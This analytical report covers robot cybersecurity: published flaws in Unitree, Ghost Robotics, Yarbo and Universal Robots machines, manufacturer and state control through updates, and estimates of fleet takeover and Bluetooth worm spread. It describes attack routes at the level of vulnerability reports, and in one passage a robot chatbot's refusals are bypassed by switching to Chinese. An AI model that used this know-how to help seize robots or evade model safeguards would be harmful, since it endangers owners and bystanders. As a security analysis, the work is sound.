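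A robot with no recorded flaws may therefore be secure, or nobody may have looked for any. The Robotic Hacking Community writes in its profile on the hacking-contest website CTFtime (*robotichackingcommunity*) that researchers have "only begun to explore" how to hack these machines.

The number of recorded flaws will probably rise even if robots become no less secure. IOActive (2026), a security firm that studied robots nine years earlier, argues that AI has removed the need for specialist knowledge to find them. In its joint study with Alias Robotics, published in March 2026, Alias's AI agent received only each robot's name and access to it, with no documentation or earlier research. Both firms stand to benefit from this argument, but it fits the case of the DJI owner who accessed data from thousands of vacuums with the help of a coding assistant.

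The database also has a commercial connection, because the security firm VicOne helped build it. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral" while promoting the firm's own robot security work. This is a reason to treat the safety judgements with some caution, though the underlying flaws are public and others can check them.

### "Over a network" often means from inside the building

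An industrial case suggests that the 65.5% is not the share of flaws that work from anywhere in the world. Universal Robots makes collaborative robots, arms that work alongside people in factories. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* describes a command injection flaw in the arms' operating system, CVE-2026-8153, with a severity score of 9.8. An attacker can exploit it without logging in, and the injected command runs with full system privileges.

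But the attack works only if the user has enabled a particular service on the robot and the attacker can reach it. Universal Robots says its products are not designed to be accessible directly from the internet, and company firewalls normally block such access. An attacker is more likely to get in through an infected computer on the same factory network, so even a flaw with a near-maximum severity score may require another break-in first.

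The standard scoring system classes attacks from the local network or Bluetooth range as "adjacent" rather than "network". If the group follows that system, its 167 records leave out some of the most serious Unitree attacks, including both of Laflamme's attacks on the G1.

In a broader count, 897 of 1,134 assessed records (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from close by. Only 8 describe flaws that require touching the hardware, and the remaining 229 presumably need someone who can already run software on the machine. However, if the 255 robot records are part of this total, more than three quarters of it concerns drones and AI software, so it is weak evidence of how close an attacker has to get to a robot.

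### Six flaws in a military robot dog

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged robot dog made by the American company Ghost Robotics. The US Air Force used one on a simulated mission in 2023. The robot's flaws are useful to compare with those of Unitree's robots because the two companies sell similar machines to very different customers.

An operator steers the Vision 60 from a tablet. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-41108 Detail*, software version 0.27.2 neither encrypted the commands nor checked who sent them. An attacker could record the traffic between tablet and robot, then imitate it to send any valid command from another computer. The commands use a version of MAVLink, a widely documented protocol, so an attacker wouldn't have to work out their format from scratch.

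GCVE lists two ways to connect to the robot remotely, Wi-Fi and the mobile phone network. An attacker must be within radio range to record Wi-Fi traffic. The mobile link could in principle allow an attack from much farther away, but the attacker would still need a way into it. CISA had recorded no exploitation by October 22, 2025. It rated the technical impact as "partial", although NVD describes full control over the robot. CISA may have been distinguishing between steering the robot and rewriting its software.

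This was one of three flaws in INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), which rates one critical and the other two high. INCIBE announced three more in July 2026, in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026). These affect version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app, and an attacker has to be on the robot's own Wi-Fi or the local network to exploit them.

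The simplest flaw is a missing login. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026) reports that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi can open its administration page, watch the cameras, move the robot and manage sensors such as GPS and the laser scanner. Modern Robotics adds that the intruder can trigger the emergency stop. The flaw scores 8.7 for severity, the same as the local-network attack on Unitree's G1.

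INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12990* (2026) covers an attack on a session in progress. The robot accepts several controllers at once without properly checking them, so someone with a modified copy of the app can join while the real operator is driving. The intruder can watch the video and "partially interact" with the robot without anyone noticing. INCIBE scores this flaw 7.7, assuming severe effects on the robot's data, integrity and availability. That seems too high if the intruder has only partial control.

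The third flaw could be the most dangerous for people standing near the robot, because it can leave the operator unable to intervene from the tablet if the robot misbehaves. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) describes an attacker on the local network who sends false address information, so that messages between the tablet and the robot pass through the attacker's computer. The attacker can then disconnect the operator and, as Modern Robotics reports, stop them from taking back control.

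Neither INCIBE notice reported a fix when it appeared. The last flaw, like CVE-2025-41108 nine months earlier, exists because the link between operator and robot lacks cryptographic protection. The two records refer to different software, so they may describe separate defects, but Ghost Robotics had evidently not secured the whole link in the meantime.

### Lawnmowers that strangers could drive

Andreas Makris, one of the researchers behind the Go1 and UniPwn findings, got into Yarbo's robots over the internet, without needing to be near them. The $5,000 machines mow lawns or clear snow, depending on the attachment. Every Yarbo has the same root password and a remote-access channel that owners cannot switch off in the settings. Makris estimates that more than 11,000 units are vulnerable, about 5,400 of them in the United States and Europe, according to Хакер.

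In a demonstration for The Verge, Makris remotely drove someone else's mower towards a journalist lying in front of it. He says the emergency stop button offers limited protection because a remote operator can release it. Journalists visited several owners and confirmed that the addresses, Wi-Fi networks and accounts he had extracted were real. These tests are good evidence that he could reach strangers' robots, but the claim that he could have controlled every active unit is an inference from their shared design.

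SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* describes a visit to one owner, a retired network architect, who had taken more care than most and kept his mower on a separate guest network with its own filters. That may have protected his other devices, but the robot still revealed where he lived.

Yarbo first defended the remote access as a diagnostic function. Makris published his findings, with three CVE numbers, before the company had fixed all the flaws. Yarbo then said it had prepared some fixes, and promised logs of remote sessions and a centre for receiving security reports. In May 2026, SlashGear reported that the company had fixed some flaws in the app but not the more serious ones in the robot's software.

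### Three further flaws in the Go2

The Go2 flaws published in early 2026 are harder to exploit from a distance than those in the mowers. Each requires the attacker to be in a different position.

The attack through the unprotected internal bus (CVE-2026-27509) requires the attacker to be on the robot's network. Laflamme and Ruikai had set out to find an attack triggered by a button on the handheld controller, because a button trigger makes the takeover persistent.

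An attacker would exploit CVE-2026-27510 through the owner's phone. The Go2 app lets users build small programs from ready-made blocks, which it stores in a database on the phone. Laflamme changed the code behind these blocks, and the robot ran his version when someone pressed the assigned button. The attacker's distance from the robot hardly matters, but a stranger would have to alter files on the phone, either by getting hold of it or by using malicious software. An ordinary malicious app would probably not be enough, because Android normally prevents one app from changing another's files.

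Both attacks end at the same program on the robot, which accepts the code it receives without checking it. Laflamme demonstrated the first attack on software version 1.1.7 and the second on 1.1.11. Unitree may have closed the first route between those versions, but if so, it left the vulnerable program in place.

How close an attacker must be to exploit the third flaw, CVE-2026-1442, depends on how they deliver the altered firmware update. A person holding the robot gains little from the flaw, because the Go2's USB port already accepts altered system images. A distant attacker would first need control of the channel that delivers updates.

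### Is a flaw without a recorded fix still open?

The database lists 127 flaws as repaired, but some of the other 128 have probably been fixed too, because a maker can repair a flaw without announcing it, as Unitree did when it revoked the Go1's tunnel key. Repairs on a company's servers are especially easy to miss, since owners install nothing and no new software version appears.

The same problem affects the comparison with AI software, for which the group found fixes in 90% of cases. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can look up the change that repaired a flaw, whereas robot makers mostly keep their code private. Explanations like missing paperwork don't easily account for the whole gap between 50% for robots and 90% for AI software, but some of it probably exists because repairs to AI software are easier to see.

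The share of flaws in the database with a known fix could also be much higher than the share of robots running fixed software. Universal Robots released a corrected version of its operating system, but each customer has to install it, and a factory may hesitate to update a robot that is in use. An update can even weaken a Yarbo's security, because it may replace a root password set by the owner with the one that all units share.

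### The same mistakes at different companies

Huang and colleagues' "Ten Deadly Sins" audit of the Go2 contains the most systematic list of design errors in a single robot. Five of the ten errors are in the robot's set-up and network connections, four are in the phone app, cloud service and chatbot, and one is in the USB port.

Besides the shared Bluetooth key and the weak ownership checks, they found that the Go2 had a fixed default password for remote login, a mistake Unitree had also made with the Go1. The phone app accepted any server's certificate, so an attacker who could intercept its traffic could pose as Unitree's cloud and read login tokens. The app also ran a small relay service that passed movement commands to the robot, and any other app on the phone could send commands through it.

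The researchers call all ten flaws critical, but that overstates the severity of at least one. The robot's chatbot refused inappropriate requests in English but answered similar ones in Chinese with insults. The researchers observed only rude speech, though they argue that such a bypass might also lead to unsafe movements.

Most of these errors are older than the Go2 and occur in other companies' products. GCVE (2020) recorded that MiR's mobile robots came with default login details printed in their user guides, which let attackers take control remotely. Alias Robotics confirmed the flaw on two models, and MiR said it might affect three more.

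| Design error | Unitree | Other makers |
|---|---|---|
| A shared secret or default password | Go1 and Go2 login, Bluetooth key before the G1 redesign | Yarbo, MiR |
| Control without a login for anyone on the network | Go2 and G1 internal bus | Vision 60, Universal Robots |
| A server that doesn't check which robot belongs to whom | G1 Bluetooth keys | DJI Romo, Shark |
| No proper check that the server is genuine | Go2 app, G1 chatbot | Ecovacs |
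| Text that the robot runs as a command | UniPwn | Universal Robots |
| Remote access that owners can't refuse | Go1 tunnel | Yarbo |

Huang and colleagues write that the Go2's weaknesses reflect problems across walking and mobile robots, not just at one company. Their audit cannot establish this by itself because it examined only one robot, but the other cases support the claim, at least for the errors in the table. Several of these errors come from trusting the local network or the first person to connect, which is convenient during development but dangerous once the robot is in someone's home or factory.

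### Is Unitree worse than its rivals?

Each Boston Dynamics Spot has its own keys, which is the best argument that Unitree's security is worse than that of other robot makers. Unitree's design was clearly worse on this point, at least until the company gave each G1 its own Bluetooth key.

Beyond that, the comparison rests on little evidence. Sabouri compares six commercial platforms using only public documentation, published flaws and research papers. A company will do well in such a comparison if it publishes reassuring documents and nobody has tested its robots. For instance, the survey describes the Swiss robot dog ANYmal as aimed at industrial inspection "with enterprise security requirements", which is what its customers expect, not a test result. Only 15 of the roughly 130 works in the survey count as direct evidence from experiments on four-legged robots.

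Alias Robotics' researchers, by contrast, judged the G1 to be the most mature commercial robot they had examined. Their judgement carries some weight because Alias has tested other makers' robots, including MiR's. Yet *Insecure Humanoids*, the company's announcement of the study, presents Unitree's humanoids as an example of how affordable robots can become tools for espionage. Both descriptions can be true if the other robots Alias tested were worse. The judgement also came before Laflamme showed two ways to get root access to the G1, and it doesn't show that the G1 is safer than Spot unless Alias examined Spot too.

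Ghost Robotics is a better comparison than Boston Dynamics in one respect, because outsiders have published flaws in its Vision 60 robot. As with the G1, a basic mistake lets attackers take control of it. Unitree handled UniPwn badly in 2025, but by August 2026 it had repaired its cloud service and paid Laflamme a bounty. INCIBE's two notices on the Vision 60 list no repair. Universal Robots did better than either company, making a corrected version available to all affected customers.

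On this evidence, Unitree's robots have serious flaws and receive unusually close attention, but it is unclear whether they are less secure than the average competitor. A single team could find out by testing a Go2, a Vision 60, a Spot and an ANYmal, with the same time and access for each. The joint study by Alias and IOActive, in which the AI agent started with equally little information about each robot, suggests that such a test would now be fairly cheap apart from the price of the robots.

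## What control do manufacturers and governments have over robots already sold?

A manufacturer can take over robots it has sold without finding a security flaw, because it built them to accept its software. It can do this mainly through over-the-air updates. Whoever can approve updates for a fleet can change what every connected robot in it does, and a government with power over the manufacturer may be able to do the same.

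### How a robot checks an update

An update starts on the maker's computers, where engineers combine the new programs into one file. In a well-designed system, a signing program then calculates the file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one letter of the file changes. The program uses the hash and a secret number called a private key to produce a digital signature.

The maker puts the file and signature on a server and notifies the robots. Each robot downloads the file, calculates its hash and checks the signature with a public key that the maker stored on the robot in advance. If the signature is valid, the robot writes the new software to its storage and restarts. Otherwise it should discard the file.

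A public key can check signatures but can't create them, so someone who takes a robot apart and copies its public key gains nothing. Someone who breaks into the download server can't make the robots accept an altered file either. By contrast, the shared Bluetooth key in UniPwn let anyone who had it send messages the robots would accept.

A valid signature on a software update proves only that someone with the private key approved that exact file, not that the software is harmless. A thief who copies the key can sign anything, and an intruder who slips code into the file before the maker signs it doesn't need the key. If the maker signs a file because an official ordered it to, the robot will install it like any other update.

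The maker can also target individual robots. Its server can identify each robot that requests an update, so the maker could offer altered software to one laboratory's robot and the ordinary version to all the others. The owner would probably not notice, because owners usually see a version number and a short description, not the code. Altering the software of a whole fleet would be riskier, since researchers sometimes analyze new versions.

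A robot that is switched off or offline receives nothing from its manufacturer until it reconnects, and some products wait for the owner's approval before installing an update. But an owner who always refuses updates also misses security fixes. A harmful update could also be hard to reverse. Makris warned IEEE RAS that an intruder's program could secretly prevent a robot from installing new firmware. A program delivered in an update could do the same.

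All this assumes that robots check signatures properly, but some don't. The flaw CVE-2026-1442 let an outsider alter a Unitree update without the robot rejecting it. A maker may also be able to control a robot without an update. SharkNinja's vacuums had a feature that ran commands from the cloud with root access, which presumably let the company do almost anything to a connected robot immediately.

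### The vacuum that stopped working

In 2025 an engineer named Harishankar reported that his $300 iLife A11 robot vacuum had been remotely disabled. According to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*, he had noticed the vacuum constantly sending data to the manufacturer. He blocked the servers that received the data but left the update servers reachable. The vacuum worked for a while, then would no longer start.

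The service centre found nothing wrong with the vacuum. Each time the centre returned it, it ran for a few days and failed again, until the centre declared it out of warranty. Harishankar then took it apart and got root access through a debugging connection that had no password. In its logs he found a command timestamped at the moment the vacuum had stopped working. He reversed the command, and the vacuum started.

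The evidence for the shutdown command is much stronger than the evidence for its motive. Tom's Hardware concludes that the maker deliberately disabled the vacuum because its owner had blocked data collection, but the article relies on Harishankar's account and includes no reply from iLife. Harishankar himself left open whether the shutdown was a punishment or an automatic rule. An automatic rule seems more likely, because the fault returned every time the vacuum went back to the network where the servers were blocked, and it seems unlikely that an employee would repeatedly notice one cheap vacuum.

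If Harishankar's account is right, this was a takeover in the full sense, since he had not agreed to it and did not know it was possible. It also shows that a maker can remotely disable a single robot in someone's home. An automatic rule could disable any number of robots without anyone deciding on each case. However, the command only stopped the vacuum, and Harishankar found no sign that anyone had steered it or watched him through it.

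### Farm machines taken from Ukraine

The other well-known case involves farm machinery, which has more in common with robots than it appears to. In 2022 Russian troops took equipment worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. According to a CNN report republished by CTV News, they took 27 machines and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. People could track the journey through the machines' GPS units. The thieves could not start the combine harvesters when they arrived because someone had locked them remotely.

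CNN's account of the lock comes from one unnamed contact in Melitopol, whose quotes are about the harvesters that reached Chechnya, not all 27 machines. There is some support from DW, which reports that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose equipment was also looted, commented on Agrotek's Facebook posts that the machines had been locked remotely.

It is unclear who sent the command. The Drive (2022) noted that none of the reports identified the person or company responsible, although John Deere can control various functions of its machines wirelessly. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, says the dealer sent it, but its source is the CNN report, which does not say this.

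The machines belonged to the dealer, who presumably wanted them locked, and the lock was an anti-theft feature, so this was not a takeover as defined here, whoever sent the command. The case is still good evidence that a remote command can work on a machine held by a hostile army hundreds of miles away, as long as the machine can receive a signal. DW notes that critics of John Deere's repair restrictions point out that the same feature would work just as well against a farmer who had paid for the tractor.

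Neither lock was necessarily permanent. Harishankar revived his vacuum, and CNN's contact said the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection. Someone with physical access to the machine, enough skill and enough time may be able to remove the maker's control, but most owners of a robot vacuum or humanoid don't have that skill.

### Orders for data and orders for software

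A government that wants to use a manufacturer's access to its robots can order the company to hand over data or to change the robots' software. A data order covers what the company already has, such as account details, telemetry or stored floor plans, and leaves the robots unchanged. A software order makes the company build something new, which could make the robots record more, send their recordings elsewhere or obey someone else.

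Unitree's video calls send the picture directly from the robot to the owner's phone where possible. If the company never receives the video, it can't hand it over when ordered to provide data. But if it were ordered to change the software, it could make the robot send a copy to a server.

### What China's intelligence law requires

China's legislature passed the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) in June 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translated in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner, 2017) and to keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help, and Article 17 lets them requisition communications equipment and buildings. Anyone who obstructs their work can face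 up to 15 days' detention or criminal charges.

The law mentions neither software updates nor backdoors. People have argued about this gap for years because of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. Huawei's lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law explicitly requires a company to install a backdoor. Lester Ross, a partner at the American law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, told the Financial Times that this argument was "disingenuous" because it ignored the general duty to cooperate. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws* also rejects it and argues that the duty applies to Chinese companies wherever they operate.

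The law's text gives Huawei's side some support. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Under Article 11, agencies should collect information about foreign-linked acts that endanger China's security and interests. On a narrow reading, this does not cover filming inside an ordinary American home. But Article 10 allows agencies to use "necessary" methods in China and abroad, and Tanner points out that the law never defines intelligence work. He also finds no clause that lets a person or company refuse.

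Jeremy Daum, of the translation site China Law Translate, also reads the law narrowly. He wrote in 2024 that Article 7 may never have been meant to make people help gather information, though he thought direct requests from the security services would still be hard to resist. Some of the support Huawei has cited is less independent. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reports that Huawei cited a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, who said Chinese institutions do not require backdoors. Huawei also cited a review by the law firm Clifford Chance, but the review states that it is not a legal opinion on Chinese law. The managing partner of the law firm Zhong Lun is a deputy Communist Party secretary.

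Scholars who read the law broadly still disagree about details. A draft from May 2017 explicitly listed companies among those who had to help, while the final version says only "organizations". Tanner treats the change as a concession, though perhaps one with little practical effect. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag* ("China's intelligence law"), thinks the drafters probably chose the vaguer word to cover every kind of organisation. She adds that the law can be read to include foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but not the foreign parents of companies in China.

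Carlsson argues that the wording of Article 7 may hardly matter, because the way power works in China makes it difficult for companies there to refuse the authorities, as it did before 2017. If she is right, neither a lawyer's opinion on Article 7 nor the location of a server can reassure a robot owner much. Unitree says its servers are in Singapore or the customer's own country, but the company in China would still decide which updates its robots receive.

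This law can also affect robots from other countries. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warns that Chinese laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist intelligence work. An American robot maker with software engineers in Shenzhen should therefore consider which of them can sign an update.

### Compulsion in Britain and the United States

British law gives the government a more explicit power to order changes to a product than China's intelligence law does. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the government to issue technical capability notices. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, describes these as secret orders that compel a company to change its services so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers. Recipients are not allowed to disclose the notices, according to Privacy International's *PI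 Apple TCN Challenge*.

The best-known notice went to Apple in January 2025. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* quotes a tribunal document saying Apple had to "provide and maintain a capability to disclose" data from its cloud backups. The obligation applied to users worldwide. The tribunal worked from "assumed facts" because the government would not confirm that the notice existed.

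The notice in effect required Apple to build a means of access, but the police would still have needed a warrant to obtain anyone's files. The warrant would have had to cover particular people, organisations or places, or a group connected to a single investigation. For a robot, the equivalent might be a hidden way to copy camera video from any unit, which officials could use only on the units named in a warrant. But once the maker has built it, a thief or another government could try to use it too.

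Apple resisted by withdrawing its strongest form of cloud encryption from British users in February 2025, and in March it went to the tribunal. American officials announced that August that Britain had backed down, but the tribunal document suggested it had not. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* mentions later reports that the government had limited the notice to users in Britain. Apple brought a second complaint in 2026. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that the tribunal, ruling in Liberty's separate case, required the government to confirm the original notice. The tribunal is due to hear the challenge to the power itself in 2027.

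The Act's notices apply to telecommunications and postal operators. The definition of a telecommunications operator is broad, but it is unclear whether it covers a robot maker that runs a message broker. The notice to Apple concerned access to data, so it is not a precedent for ordering a company to move a robot.

American authorities have strong powers to demand data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US provider must hand over data it controls even if the server is abroad. The authorities' power to demand new software is much less certain. JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* notes that the US-British agreement based on that act does not require companies to be able to decrypt data.

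The closest American precedent for ordering a manufacturer to update a robot is from 2016, when a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign special software for one locked iPhone. The phone's user, one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, had died, and his employer owned the phone. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that gives courts general power to issue orders. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful.

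| | Data the maker holds | Changes to software | How a company can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Agencies can demand help and examine files | Not mentioned, but the duty to assist may cover it | Complaints, with no stated way to suspend a demand |
| United Kingdom | Warrants | Technical capability notices, if the maker counts as an operator | A tribunal |
| United States | Warrants and other orders, including for data abroad | Unsettled since 2016 | Federal courts |

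On paper, Britain has the clearest power of the three countries to order software changes. In practice, the countries differ in what happens when a company objects. Apple fought the British and American governments in public and kept selling phones in both countries. Tanner notes that American companies have often sued over secret demands for information, whereas China's law sets out no procedure for such a lawsuit. Open resistance would probably be far more dangerous for a Chinese robot maker, which is a good reason to worry more about its updates than about Apple's.

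### Was the Go1's tunnel deliberate?

None of this proves that anyone has used a robot maker's access for spying. The most direct accusation concerned the Go1's undocumented tunnel. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House committee on China, told Axios that the tunnel was "an intentional and dangerous breach of our national security". He said his committee was investigating, but his statement gave no evidence of intent. Unitree said it had built the tunnel to demonstrate remote control, and blamed hackers for stealing a key.

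Makris and Finisterre took neither side. They wrote that the tunnel's presence without the user's knowledge "can be seen as malicious", whether or not anyone had abused it. After finding the Bluetooth flaw as well, Makris asked whether Unitree was creating such vulnerabilities on purpose or through sloppy development, and told IEEE RAS that "both answers are equally bad".

He is right about the immediate danger, since an intruder can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one. But what an owner should do next depends on whether the company planted the flaw. A company that was careless can hire security staff, pay for outside audits and release fixes. If the company planted the flaw, its next update might contain another, and installing that update would be a mistake.

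The public evidence weakly suggests carelessness rather than spying. Most of the Go1s that used the tunnel connected from China, which would be odd for a tool aimed at foreigners. A spy would also have reason to keep others out, but Unitree gave every robot the same well-known password and left the camera page without a login. Other companies made similar mistakes. Still, a spy might prefer a flaw that looks like an accident, and the same channel can serve both customer support and surveillance.

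Better evidence of intent would have to come from inside the companies. The tunnel provider's logs, if they still exist, might show who opened connections and to which robots. Repeated night-time connections to robots in university laboratories, from an account with no support role, would be hard to explain innocently. Emails and design documents could show who asked for the tunnel and why nobody told the owners. Code in the robot's software that hid its activity or ran only for certain customers would be much stronger evidence of intent than a missing password.

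### Has a government commanded a consumer robot?

Published accounts of the takeovers of Unitree, DJI, Shark, Yarbo and Ecovacs robots do not identify a government as the operator. Nearly all known operators were researchers or owners experimenting with their own machines. Nobody has publicly identified the people who shouted abuse through Ecovacs vacuums in 2024, but their behaviour does not look like espionage.

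The US government treats state control of robots as a serious possibility. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted foreign-made advanced robots in July, it quoted a finding by national security agencies that hostile actors could use data from such robots "to remotely commandeer" them (FCC, 2026). The FCC's notice presents this as a risk and cites no incident. The finding also doesn't distinguish data collection from control, although collecting data from a robot doesn't by itself let anyone control its movement.

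The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no maker has ever sent a robot an altered update on a government's behalf. An altered update for a single robot would carry a valid signature and arrive through the normal channel. The maker's staff might know about it, but both China's intelligence law and Britain's notices require those who help to keep it secret. The owner would see the robot restart after an update and seem to work as before.

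## How many robots could be seized at once, and what could they be made to do?

A manufacturer could in principle send commands to every robot that connects to its servers. An outsider with a stolen key or a security flaw will usually get fewer, because some robots are switched off, some have repaired software, and some give an intruder the camera but not the motors. Multiplying these shares gives a rough estimate:

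robots seizable = fleet size × share online × share vulnerable × share in which the access reaches the motors

The last share doesn't matter for spying alone. Analysts count humanoid shipments fairly well, but nobody has published good figures for the other three terms, so the results are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

### How many humanoids are there?

Unitree (2026) says it delivered more than 5,500 humanoids to customers in 2025 and built more than 6,500. These figures leave out its robot dogs and wheeled robots. The research firm Omdia credited Unitree with only 4,200 of the roughly 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that another firm, Counterpoint Research, put the worldwide total at 16,000.

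Makers shipped far more humanoid robots in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts over 22,000 in the first half of the year, including more than 7,000 from Unitree. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives lower figures, 19,100 in total and 5,900 from Unitree. IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and a Unitree share of 26.1%, or about 4,200 robots. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) puts the worldwide total for the first nine months at over 38,000.

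Unitree's figure for 2025 and Counterpoint's for 2026 add up to about 16,700 Unitree humanoids. Unitree's rival AgiBot had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Researchers quoted in heise's *39C3*, a report on a December 2025 hacker congress, said Unitree had sold over 50,000 G1s. That number can't be right if the shipment counts are even roughly correct, but it may include robot dogs.

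More than 80% of the humanoids installed in 2025 were in China. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, writes that they went mainly to training centres, research laboratories, logistics and factories. Counterpoint attributed over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. In the rival count, more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses, perhaps because paid performances were counted as commercial.

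The distance between robots matters a great deal for a Bluetooth worm but hardly at all for an attack over the internet. Most of Unitree's customers buy a few robots at a time for research or entertainment, IT Home reports, but AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of 2026.

### A stolen key, a cloud flaw and a worm

The table applies the formula to one real case and three hypothetical ones.

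| Case | Fleet | Share online | Share vulnerable | Access reaches the motors | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 tunnel key, 2025 | 1,919 ever connected (measured) | 0.1% (measured) | 100% (inferred from the shared design) | 100% (inferred) | 2 |
| Stolen key for Unitree's humanoid updates | 16,700 (from shipments) | 30% in a day (assumed) | 50% install updates without asking (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | About 2,500 |
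| Flaw in Unitree's cloud service | 16,700 (from shipments) | 30% in a day (assumed) | 80%, if that many are G1s (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | About 4,000 |
| Bluetooth worm at one show | 40 (assumed) | 90% switched on (assumed) | 50% have old firmware (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | At most 18 |

The thief in the second row also needs some control over the channel that delivers updates. With that control, the thief could replace the motion software, so the last share is probably close to 100%. Waiting longer than a day would catch more robots as they reconnected, but would also give Unitree more time to notice.

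The cloud case has some evidence behind it. Qu, Xu and Xiao of the security firm Darknavy write in *Skynet Starter Kit*, the abstract of their talk at that congress, that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. By combining this flaw with one in the robot's chatbot, they got root access, live camera video and control of the speaker. They don't say how many robots they tested, so "any" is presumably an inference from the shared design. They also don't list remote movement among the results of this attack, but root access on the G1's motion computer would allow it, and Laflamme later got that access by other means.

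The share of robots online is the least certain number in this estimate. An attacker using the cloud flaw could seize about 670 robots if 5% connected on a given day, and about 8,000 if 60% did. The two counts of Unitree's shipments for early 2026 differ by less than a fifth, so better sales data would improve the estimate much less than a single measurement of how many G1s are online.

All these numbers are small next to household fleets. The Shark flaw may have exposed over 670,000 vacuums in one cloud region, more than 150 times the cloud estimate for Unitree's humanoids. An attacker seeking robots that can hit people would have far fewer to seize.

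### When does a Bluetooth worm keep spreading?

Makris told IEEE RAS that once robots infect each other, an attacker "might have access to an army of robots". Whether that happens depends mostly on how many other robots each infected robot infects, on average, before someone cleans it, a number epidemiologists call R.

If R, the average number of robots each infected robot goes on to infect, is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. One infected robot then leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infections, including its own, which is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until few uninfected robots remain within range.

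R is roughly the number of vulnerable robots within range multiplied by the chance of infecting each one in time. In a laboratory with a single G1, R is zero unless someone brings the robot within range of others.

In a warehouse or show with forty robots, all vulnerable and within range of each other, each robot has 39 neighbours. The worm can spread if its chance of infecting any one of them is above 1 in 39, or 2.6%. If the chance is 5%, each infected robot initially infects about two others on average, so R is about 2. In the standard epidemic model, the share z that eventually becomes infected satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz). For an R of 2, this gives about 80%, or 32 of the forty robots, though there is roughly a one in five chance that the outbreak dies out after a few infections.

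The outbreak is much smaller if some robots are immune. Under the table's assumptions, only 18 of the forty are switched on and have old firmware, so each infected robot has 17 vulnerable neighbours. At the same 5% chance, R falls to 0.85, and the outbreak infects at most about seven robots on average. Updating half of the robots also helps protect the other half.

A worm could also be much more reliable than this. Fanatical Futurist reports that in Darknavy's demonstration at the GEEKCon event, the second robot was taken over in less than three minutes. If every attempt worked and took three minutes, the number of infected robots would double each time, and all forty would be infected within 18 minutes. Few operators would work out what was happening in that time.

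The worm can spread beyond the building only if infected robots travel. If the forty robots return to forty laboratories, the outbreak stops until some of them come near other robots. A worm would spread more easily through rental companies and repair workshops, where robots come near many others. Counterpoint writes that AgiBot's X series is common in China's rental market for performances. Unitree's customers mostly buy in small numbers, so a worm in its humanoids would more likely take over dozens of robots in one place than thousands across a country.

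This is only a model, and nobody has measured R for any robot. Laflamme's test with two G1s does not show how often infection would succeed in a crowded hall.

### Spying, entering networks and disabling robots

Spying requires the least control, and almost every type of robot is useful for it. In a March 2026 study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at Alias Robotics and IOActive found that the Hookii Neomow, a robot lawnmower, sent its GPS position every 30 seconds without encryption and had stored 456 megabytes of three-dimensional maps of the property.

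The team also found that an outside client had stayed connected to Hookii's message broker for 49 days and downloaded 725 megabytes. The client might have been a contractor, an owner's home-automation program, or a stranger collecting other people's data, but the team did not determine which.

The mower also has its own mobile phone modem, and no documented setting lets the owner switch it off. Traffic over the modem bypasses the home router, so the router cannot filter it. An intruder who got into the mower this way could presumably reach the home network over Wi-Fi, although the researchers did not report trying it.

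A humanoid could in theory do something similar in a building whose computers have no internet connection. In their 2025 paper on the G1, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the robot as a platform for attacks inside such "air-gapped" facilities. This is plausible because the robot can walk and carries a computer and radios. But nobody has demonstrated it, and the staff would have to let the robot in.

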